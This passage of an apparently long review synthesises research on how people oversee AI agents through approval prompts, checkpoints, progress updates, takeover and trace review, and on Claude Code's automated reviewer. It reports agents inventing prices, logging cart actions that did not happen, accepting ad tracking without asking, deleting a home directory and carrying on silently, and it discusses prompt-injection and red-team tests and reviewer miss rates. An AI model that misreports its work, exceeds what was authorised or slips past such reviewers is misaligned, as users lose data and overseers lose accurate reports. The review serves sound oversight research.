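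Hossain and colleagues also found that people's average Brier score fell from 0.210 to 0.143 with better prompts. This score is the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. The drop doesn't show that people became better at knowing which of their decisions to doubt, because someone who was 80% sure of every decision would have improved by about as much just by being right more often.

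### Organising the facts

The last two designs presented the same facts differently. The log listed every earlier step in order. The other design quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action, and stated what the action would do given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the prompt stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the restriction.

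People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the organised version and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised version, but the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The organised version also saved about 5 seconds per decision, though this estimate was only slightly more certain. Most of the benefit came from giving people the facts at all. Compared with the first design, unsafe approvals fell by 27 with the log and by another 10 with the organised version.

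The organised version didn't help with the most complex cases, in which the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each design. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much and that a diagram of where the file came from might work better.

The software that writes a statement of consequences can also make mistakes, but participants saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other 6. When parts of the agent's record were missing, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. A reviewer who relied on the monitor would probably approve the violations it missed. Nobody has yet tested how often people notice that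 such a statement is wrong.

If the monitor is this good, it could also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small open models as the agents. The block cut the number of runs in which unsafe actions went through from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 benign tasks. These results look better than the human reviewers' results, which were 24% of unsafe requests let through and 14% of benign ones refused, though the cases were not the same.

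However, the monitor needs a nearly complete record of what the agent did and a restriction clear enough for software to check. "Summary totals only" is clear enough, but a user's feelings about lounge passes probably aren't. It seems sensible to let software trace where a file came from and to ask the user only about what they want.

### When bad actions are rare

Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and 39% of the actions in Yan's were overreach. It is unclear how these rates compare with real use. Mild overreach may be common. Zhang and colleagues found that seven language models made about 0.7 unnecessary tool calls per request on average, in tasks where a single call was often enough. The models made almost none when the request was precise, so users can prevent some overreach by saying exactly what they want. But most users will rarely see an agent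 propose something as serious as sending confidential records to the wrong person.

People tend to miss things they rarely encounter. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. When targets were rare instead of present about half the time, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present. Their ability to tell a target from a distractor did not change reliably. In some of these experiments, the share of targets people missed rose from about 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets were rarer.

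The effect could be smaller for approving actions than for searching images. It was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, which seldom happens when someone approves an agent's actions. The smaller studies also tended to report the largest shifts, so the average may be too high. On the other hand, an approval prompt implies that the agent recommends going ahead. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, and those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling which sets contained the theme, but it didn't prevent this shift.

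With the best prompt, reviewers refused one benign request in seven, which would soon become annoying in daily work. Suppose that a user of a mostly reliable agent refuses only one benign request in fifty, but is as good as the volunteers at telling unsafe requests from benign ones. According to the signal-detection formulas, that user would stop an estimated 39% of unsafe requests with the best prompt, instead of 76%, and 21% with the short description, instead of 45%. These estimates don't include any loss of attention from answering many prompts.

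## Watching and stepping in instead of approving every action

In the experiments with approval prompts, people who reviewed every action still let many bad ones through, and most of the actions they reviewed were fine. An agent could instead ask at a few chosen points, report its progress without asking, let the user take over at any time, or leave a record for the user to inspect. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly against an agent that works alone or reports only at the end. Users finished sooner, felt better informed and, in one small study, got much better results than the agent alone. There is little evidence that they became better at telling when the agent was wrong.

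### Choosing when to ask

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked seeing the work only when it was finished, but one of the seven also said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

When a result was wrong, people usually went back to the start of the agent's record and looked through the steps until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model of what a check costs and saves, with four main terms:

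- $t_c$ is the time the user needs to confirm that the work so far is right.
- $t_d$ is the time the user needs to inspect one earlier step when looking for an error.
- $t_r$ is the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- $p$ is the chance that the agent gets a step right.

In the model, an error spoils every later step, so the longer the user waits to check, the more steps there are to search and redo. If all steps are equally reliable, the expected extra time for a stretch of $n$ steps that ends with a check is roughly

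$$E(n) = t_c + \sum_{m=1}^{n} p^{m-1}(1-p)\,\big[\,m\,t_d + (n-m+1)\,t_r\,\big]$$

The sum covers each step where the first error could occur. If it occurs at step $m$, the user inspects $m$ steps and the agent redoes that step and all later ones. This simplified version assumes that the redone steps are correct. Zhou and colleagues allow them to fail again, let the times and probabilities differ between steps, and work backwards from the end of the task to find the places for checks that minimize the expected time.

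Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right and the user checks its work after every four steps. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. (Zhou and colleagues used these times to simulate image editing.) There is a 10% chance that the first of the four steps is wrong. The user would then inspect one step and the agent would redo all four, which takes 43 seconds and so adds 4.3 seconds on average. Errors that start at the second, third or fourth step add 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 seconds on average. Checking and correcting four steps therefore takes about 21.5 seconds, and doing so for a twelve-step task takes about 64.

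The table gives the extra seconds for the same twelve-step task with different numbers of evenly spaced checks.

| Checks | Agent right on 90% of steps | Agent right on 99% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the end) | 77 | 20 |
| 2 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 64 | 34 |
| 4 | 69 | 43 |
| 6 | 82 | 62 |
| 12 (every step) | 136 | 122 |

With the weaker agent, two or three checks are best, and checking every step takes about twice as long. With the better agent, a single check at the end takes the least time. Zhou and colleagues' full model shows the same pattern. For a sixteen-step task, the best plan under the model is to check nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, and only the finished result if it gets 99% right. If some steps are less reliable than others, the checks cluster around the less reliable ones.

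However, the model assumes that users notice every error when they check and never spoil a correct step ($d$ is 100% and $f$ is zero in the break-even model). In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, though in two of these it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. The model also counts only time, so it treats a permanent deletion as no worse than any other step that takes ten seconds to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

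### Checking along the way compared with checking at the end

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and cooked in the video game Overcooked. Each person did each type of task twice with similar content, once with checks at the model's recommended points and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its error at the same point both times.

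Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checks along the way, compared with 265 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. People spent more time confirming but less time looking for errors, and the agent had less work to redo. Each check was about 38% quicker, since people only had to consider the most recent steps.

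Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but by only 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, the checks made the task 4.5% slower, because users had already stopped several times to confirm correct work.

Most participants (39 of 48) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. However, they had nothing else to do while the agent worked, and waiting for it took up 78% of the total time. Someone who answers emails in the meantime might prefer a slower agent that interrupts less.

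Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to check carefully. The results cover time and preference, not how often people missed an error. They also don't show that a few checks are better than approving every action, because nobody in the experiment did the latter. Zhou and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, with 5,000 runs of each schedule. Checking nearly every step was slow in those runs, but the simulated users noticed every error.

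### Progress updates

An agent can also keep the user informed without asking for a decision. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Are You Doing?* with 45 employees of a car company, who spoke to an assistant in a mock-up of a car. One request was to take the user to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and add a charging stop if the battery would run low.

Each participant used two versions of the assistant. The silent version acknowledged the request and said nothing more until its final answer. The other announced, in speech and on a screen, what it was doing and what it had found, for example that it had located Lukas Bergheim in the contacts. Both versions took 26 seconds for a three-step task and 45 seconds for a six-step task. In half the tasks, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

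With updates, people rated the assistant about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale, even though it took just as long. Their trust rose by about 0.3 points on another seven-point scale, which was only just statistically significant. Task load fell by about 4 points out of 100. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected it to rise because the updates gave people more to listen to, but the updates made waiting less frustrating. Several participants also said small pieces of information were easier to take in than one long answer at the end.

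Kirmayr and colleagues did not measure calibration. They scripted the assistant's replies, and it completed the requests, so the extra trust was justified. But the experiment doesn't show whether the updates would also have raised trust in an assistant that was taking the user to the wrong Mr Bergheim. Hearing the full name might have alerted the user to the mistake, or it might have made the assistant sound more competent.

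The rise in trust seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that approving actions left trust unchanged. Part of the explanation may be that Kirmayr's participants tried both versions, which makes a difference easy to notice, whereas participants in the study by He and colleagues each used only one. The silent assistant also left people wondering what was going on, while the agent in the study by He and colleagues showed everyone its plan.

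In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates from a new assistant and fewer once it had proved reliable. Reducing updates at that point would leave users with the least information when they are also most inclined to stop looking. Most participants also wanted the assistant to check with them before doing anything with serious consequences, and some mentioned contacts and emails, but they were happy to let it choose a fast-food restaurant by itself.

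### Taking over and handing back

Some agents let users do part of the work themselves. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that highlights the agent's next action on the web page, explains it, and carries it out after at most five seconds unless the user objects. This resembles management by exception in the cockpit. The user can reject the action, click through a few steps manually, and then return control to the agent, which continues from there with a record of what the user did.

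They tried it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a test that uses working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum:

| Who did the task | Tasks completed correctly | Agent's steps per task | User's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| User alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| User with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| User with Llama 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

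With GPT-4o, users carried out only 15.2% of the steps, and the pair succeeded nearly twice as often as the agent alone. With Llama 8B, a much weaker model, users carried out almost half of the steps, and the pair did worse than a user alone. That result is a little surprising, since combinations of people and AI have tended to do well when the people are better at the task than the AI. But the gap of 8 points is only about two tasks out of 27, so it could easily be chance.

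The same goes for the advantage of user and GPT-4o together over a user alone, which is also fewer than two tasks. Their advantage over GPT-4o alone is much larger, as one would expect when someone who is right 89% of the time supervises an agent that is right 48% of the time.

The users were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system and presumably watched it closely. The agent judged whether it had succeeded, but the users could overrule it, so people with an interest in the outcome had some influence on the score.

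Counting steps also makes the user's share of the work look smaller than it was. A user has to watch the agent's steps to know when to intervene, even if they click only once. Huq and colleagues don't report how long the tasks took, so it isn't clear whether working with the agent saved any time.

People usually intervened when the agent was stuck (for instance, repeating an invalid action) or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. These errors are easy to notice while watching. A flight search with the wrong date would look like normal progress and be harder to spot in five seconds.

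### Supervising an agent on a misleading website

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), examines agents that operate ordinary screens and encounter dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box that is already ticked or a fee that appears only late in a purchase. In one case, an agent powered by GPT-4o was supposed to subscribe to a content creator. It misread a confusingly worded box as requiring it to accept personalised advertising in order to subscribe, and it accepted without asking the user.

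Tang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of dark patterns, or manipulative designs, on agents alone, people alone and people supervising an agent. The supervisors could watch the agent, override it and let it resume. Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the dark patterns, but together they still fell for some. Supervising also increased people's mental load and caused attentional tunnelling, where they concentrated on one part of a scene and missed the rest.

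People working alone fell for dark patterns mostly through habit and mental shortcuts, while agents fell for them because they put finishing the task first. Some agents recognised a dark pattern and went along with it anyway. This is a problem if the agent decides when to involve the user, because it may recognise a dark pattern and not tell them.

### When users can intervene but miss the error

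Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, combines most of these controls. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over its browser, run several tasks at once, and approve actions that can't be undone. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm use it on three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the results were wrong in 16 of 31 attempts:

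| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant into the online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The study didn't test the agent alone, so these figures don't show how much the users contributed. They are far below the 95% that three authors achieved with CowPilot, but the tasks were different. These users were also new to the system and dividing their attention, which is closer to how most people would use an agent.

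In the aquarium task, the agent made up a youth price six times because it couldn't find the real one. Three of the users noticed, but none of them ended up with the right answer. One person saw that the agent was not on the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it.

In the only failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart contained two. Zhou and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch, such as a log entry about selecting 4 July next to a screenshot with 9 July selected. An approval prompt that relies on the agent's description could mislead users in the same way.

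Other research on shared control is more encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite experiments by Shao and colleagues with a system called Collaborative Gym, in which working together improved performance with both real and simulated users, although communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users.

### Finding an error in the agent's record

A user who comes back to a finished task has to check the trace, the record of the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots, for errors. Participants found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

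People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect task difficulty. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. An agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong price at one of them. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment similarly found flawed plans convincing.

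Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then added the checklist to the original trace, linked each item to its evidence, and tested this display with 12 new participants. Each person judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in this table are not in the paper but follow from the averages it reports.

| | Original display | New display |
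|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected two fewer right answers. They recognised the same number of wrong answers as before. They seem to have done so 41 seconds faster, but with so few people that difference could be chance.

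The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, but with the new display they were about equally sure. Double-checking only the answers they felt unsure about would therefore have caught some of the errors with the original display, but would have helped little with the new one. These results are based on just 11 accepted errors for each display, and the rise in confidence in wrong answers is only just distinguishable from chance.

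Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks were partly to blame. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants could also open the websites themselves, and many redid the task, which few people would do in everyday use. This may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

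*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study in which programmers reviewed an agent's work containing planted defects, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with the defect. In these terms, the new display increased perceived oversight, at least as far as confidence measures it, but did not change effective oversight.

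### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What the user sees | When the user can act | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled checks (Zhou and colleagues) | The current state and the steps so far | At each check | Speed, compared with one check at the end |
| Progress updates (Kirmayr and colleagues) | Plans and interim results | After the final answer | Trust, perceived speed and task load |
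| Takeover on the web (Huq and colleagues) | The next action, for up to five seconds | At any moment | Results, compared with the agent alone |
| Supervising on misleading websites (Tang and colleagues) | The agent at work on the screen | At any moment | Avoidance of manipulative designs |
| Inspecting the trace with a checklist (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | The whole record, with requirements and assumptions | After the agent has finished | Perhaps the speed of finding errors |

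Results improved when users could step in during the task, which makes sense because noticing an error helps little if it's too late to fix it. But the Magentic-UI users had more controls than anyone else and still ended up with wrong results about half the time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a similar finding from a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers. The choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on how well users could correct them.

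Calibration is the least studied of these outcomes. The trace study comes closest to measuring it, because it compared people's confidence with whether the agent was right. With the new display, their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether the agent was right. The in-car study measured people's trust but did not expose them to any agent errors. An agent that reports its progress well may therefore be pleasant to use and gain people's trust without helping them recognise its mistakes.

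Scheduled checks also need to show the right information. A check after every fourth step requires the user to judge four steps together, and the prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that people do this badly if they see only the latest action. Combining the two ideas seems promising. A model like that of Zhou and colleagues could determine when to prompt the user, and the prompt could state the combined consequences of the steps they are approving. If that statement is wrong, it could create false confidence, as the checklist may have done.

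For the trip to Amsterdam, a single check at the end might be fastest, because the agent takes only four actions and usually gets them right. But by then it would have bought both tickets. If it ran both searches first and then asked once, showing the dates and times of both flights next to the user's request, the user could catch a wrong date before paying. A progress update with the same details would help only if the user was listening and could stop the agent in time. A trace would show the wrong date just as clearly, but the user would find it after the purchase.

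## How people use approval in deployed agents: logs, interviews and damage reports

People in experiments supervise an agent because researchers ask them to, but users of deployed agents have their own work to finish, and many turn off the approval prompts. In Claude Code logs, users approve nearly every prompt they see, and in a test that Anthropic commissioned, most people approved even a clearly dangerous command. Interviews and reports of damaged files help explain why. None of these sources compares what users believe about an agent with whether it was right, so they are better evidence of reliance than of trust.

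### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision of Claude Code changes as people use it more. At the time, the agent asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median is about 45 seconds.)

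As users gain experience, they can both turn off approval prompts more often and interrupt the agent more often, because interrupting partly replaces approving. Someone who sees each action beforehand can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic therefore argues that experienced users still supervise, but differently.

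This is plausible, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose people interrupt a share $x$ of turns when they approve actions and a share $y$ when they don't, whatever their experience, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Then

$$0.8x + 0.2y = 5\% \qquad 0.6x + 0.4y = 9\%$$

which gives $x$ = 1% and $y$ = 21%. People would have to interrupt one turn in five without prompts but only one in a hundred with them. It seems more likely that experienced users also have other reasons to interrupt, such as harder tasks.

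Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped the agent because they already had enough help (7%) or because their requirements had changed (5%).

The figures also don't show that experience leads a person to approve actions individually less often. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automation from the start. People who tried the agent and gave up appear only in the figures for newcomers.

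Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also do different work. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and reports that a typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Claude rated expertise by how well people seemed to know the subject of the task, not by how long they had used the product. Someone whose prompts set off 12 actions has more reason to turn off approval than someone whose prompts set off five, even if they trust the agent equally. The work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026, as the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

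Approval prompts were on by default for new users, so part of the rise from 20% to 40% may just reflect people discovering that they could turn them off.

The autonomy study also suggests that agents could ask for approval before irreversible actions without prompting users often. Claude rated nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, or about one in 125. However, Claude may misjudge what a user can undo, and nearly half of the rated actions were software work, where changes are comparatively easy to undo.

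### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure in an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Anthropic suggests that with a rate this high, many users must be clicking through by reflex. They may well be, but the rate alone can't show it, because it depends on how many of the actions deserved refusal. Each row of this table describes a made-up user who refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts:

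| Actions that deserved refusal | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |

All four users approve 97% of actions, but the first makes no mistakes and the last does about as well as someone who refuses at random. A better agent would also raise the approval rate by proposing fewer bad actions, so the rise from 93% to 97% doesn't necessarily mean people became less careful.

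Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more critically than at single actions. Another possible explanation is that plans need changes more often, and rejecting a plan is a natural way to ask for them. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues trusted most of the flawed plans, though they had much less at stake than a programmer whose project the plan would change.

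The 97% also leaves out every action for which users have turned off the prompt. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Some 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

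### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

To test whether people refuse the right actions, researchers need prompts they know to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

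Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the other counts in this table follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode let through, so they were a poor backup for it.

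In the experiments with approval prompts, people who reviewed every action stopped between 45% and 76% of the bad ones, far more than these testers did. But their only task was to judge actions, and a large share of the actions were bad. The testers had coding to do and saw one bad command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to normal use. However, they were working in a practice environment and might have hesitated if a risky command could erase their own work, so the 13.6% may be too low for real projects.

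The test also provides the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in people's attention as prompts accumulate. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the timing at random, so some of the decline may come from differences between people. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

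### False alarms and misses

The test counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Anthropic's earlier post reports both kinds of error for the version of auto mode it described. In that version, a quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged.

| Test set | Type of error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
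|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Many of the 52 may be harder than a typical dangerous action. But they come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so human review had already caught some of them.

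If 10 of 10,000 proposed actions were dangerous, users would stop one or two of them at the rates above, and would refuse about 300 actions in total. Auto mode would stop eight or nine of the dangerous actions and wrongly block about 40 others. These rates come from different people and tasks, so the comparison is only approximate. Many of the users' refusals would also be useful for reasons other than danger, such as a preference for a different approach. An automated reviewer can't take such preferences into account unless the user has stated them.

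One advantage the reviewer has over a user is that it doesn't see the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them, along with the results of earlier actions, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a dangerous command. A user's approval prompt often includes the agent's description, which may be wrong. But without the earlier results, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the ID in a proposal to cancel "job abc123", or made it up.

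Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations in this mode include at least one interruption. So automated review can work without interrupting most conversations, but these figures, like the 97%, don't measure how many of the decisions were right.

### How far Anthropic's evidence goes

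When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans from 14 August 2026, it said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. But only two of the safety results in the announcement, one of them from the test with the dangerous command, include people approving actions.

The other is an analysis of sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A model rated how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

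These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten sessions with serious harm, and the system flagged 159 sessions with manual approval but 417 with auto mode. The percentages would still be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The analysis is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the test.

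Anthropic also reports that, among teams and enterprises that adopted auto mode, people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or sets of proposed code changes). Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned anyone to auto mode at random, so productive programmers may be more likely to turn it on. More pull requests also aren't necessarily more useful work. So we can't tell from this figure how much anyone's output would rise if they stopped approving actions.

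The other two safety tests didn't include manual approval. Trajectory Labs tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack an agent. None of its 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection seems to have come from the models and not from the reviewer. The safety firm Apollo Research wrote attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

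Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells models for long unattended tasks, which approval prompts interrupt. It also commissioned the two outside tests. In independent work, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. That was several months before the default changed, and Anthropic has since revised the reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) also tests auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its results don't describe the product Anthropic ships.

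Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests. Following them looks like ordinary work, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise the danger. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

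### Why people approve

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about their reasons, first in interviews between June and August 2026 and then in a survey based on the answers. Of the 107 respondents who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. (People could give more than one answer.)

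Many of the reasons for approving had little to do with whether the agent deserved trust. One interviewee said having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. Another described skipping review altogether three hours before a deadline. A third had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

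Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision next time. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier post, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Sometimes it counted the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as agreement, and if the user gave that approval by reflex, they hadn't really decided on either action.

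Practitioners give some prompts more attention than others, though. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Paying little attention to a request to search some files may therefore be a sensible way to save time, provided people recognise dangerous prompts when they appear. Most of Anthropic's testers did not recognise them.

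Approval can also reflect trust in safeguards rather than in the agent. Most respondents (82.2%) were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a bad command can do less damage. Someone with good backups might approve nearly everything while expecting the agent to make mistakes.

These accounts are self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. The researchers also recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. But practitioners had little reason to falsely say they approved actions because they were tired or rushed, so the interviews are good evidence that such approvals happen, but they don't show how often.

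### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of the 290 reports, the agent had done harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the symbol also stands for that directory.

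User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approving them individually, and in 31, the prompt was too uninformative for a good decision. (Six reports must have involved both.)

Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Even an attentive user could approve it without realising what the code will do, so showing fewer prompts wouldn't solve the problem.

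User review contributed to more than a third of the reports, but this share is not its failure rate. A failure rate would require knowing how many sessions went well, and people rarely report those. Reports also omit most cases where approval worked, because a deletion that the user refused causes no damage to report.

The same problem prevents a comparison between automatic and manual approval. About 28% of the reports involve auto-approval, and 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that bypassing the checks adds little risk, because they cover different products and periods, and some reports may not mention the approval setting. An unattended session may also contain far more actions than a supervised one.

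The reports are better evidence of how things go wrong. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so users can't rely on agents to report their own mistakes. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but in 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, the user could not fully recover the data.

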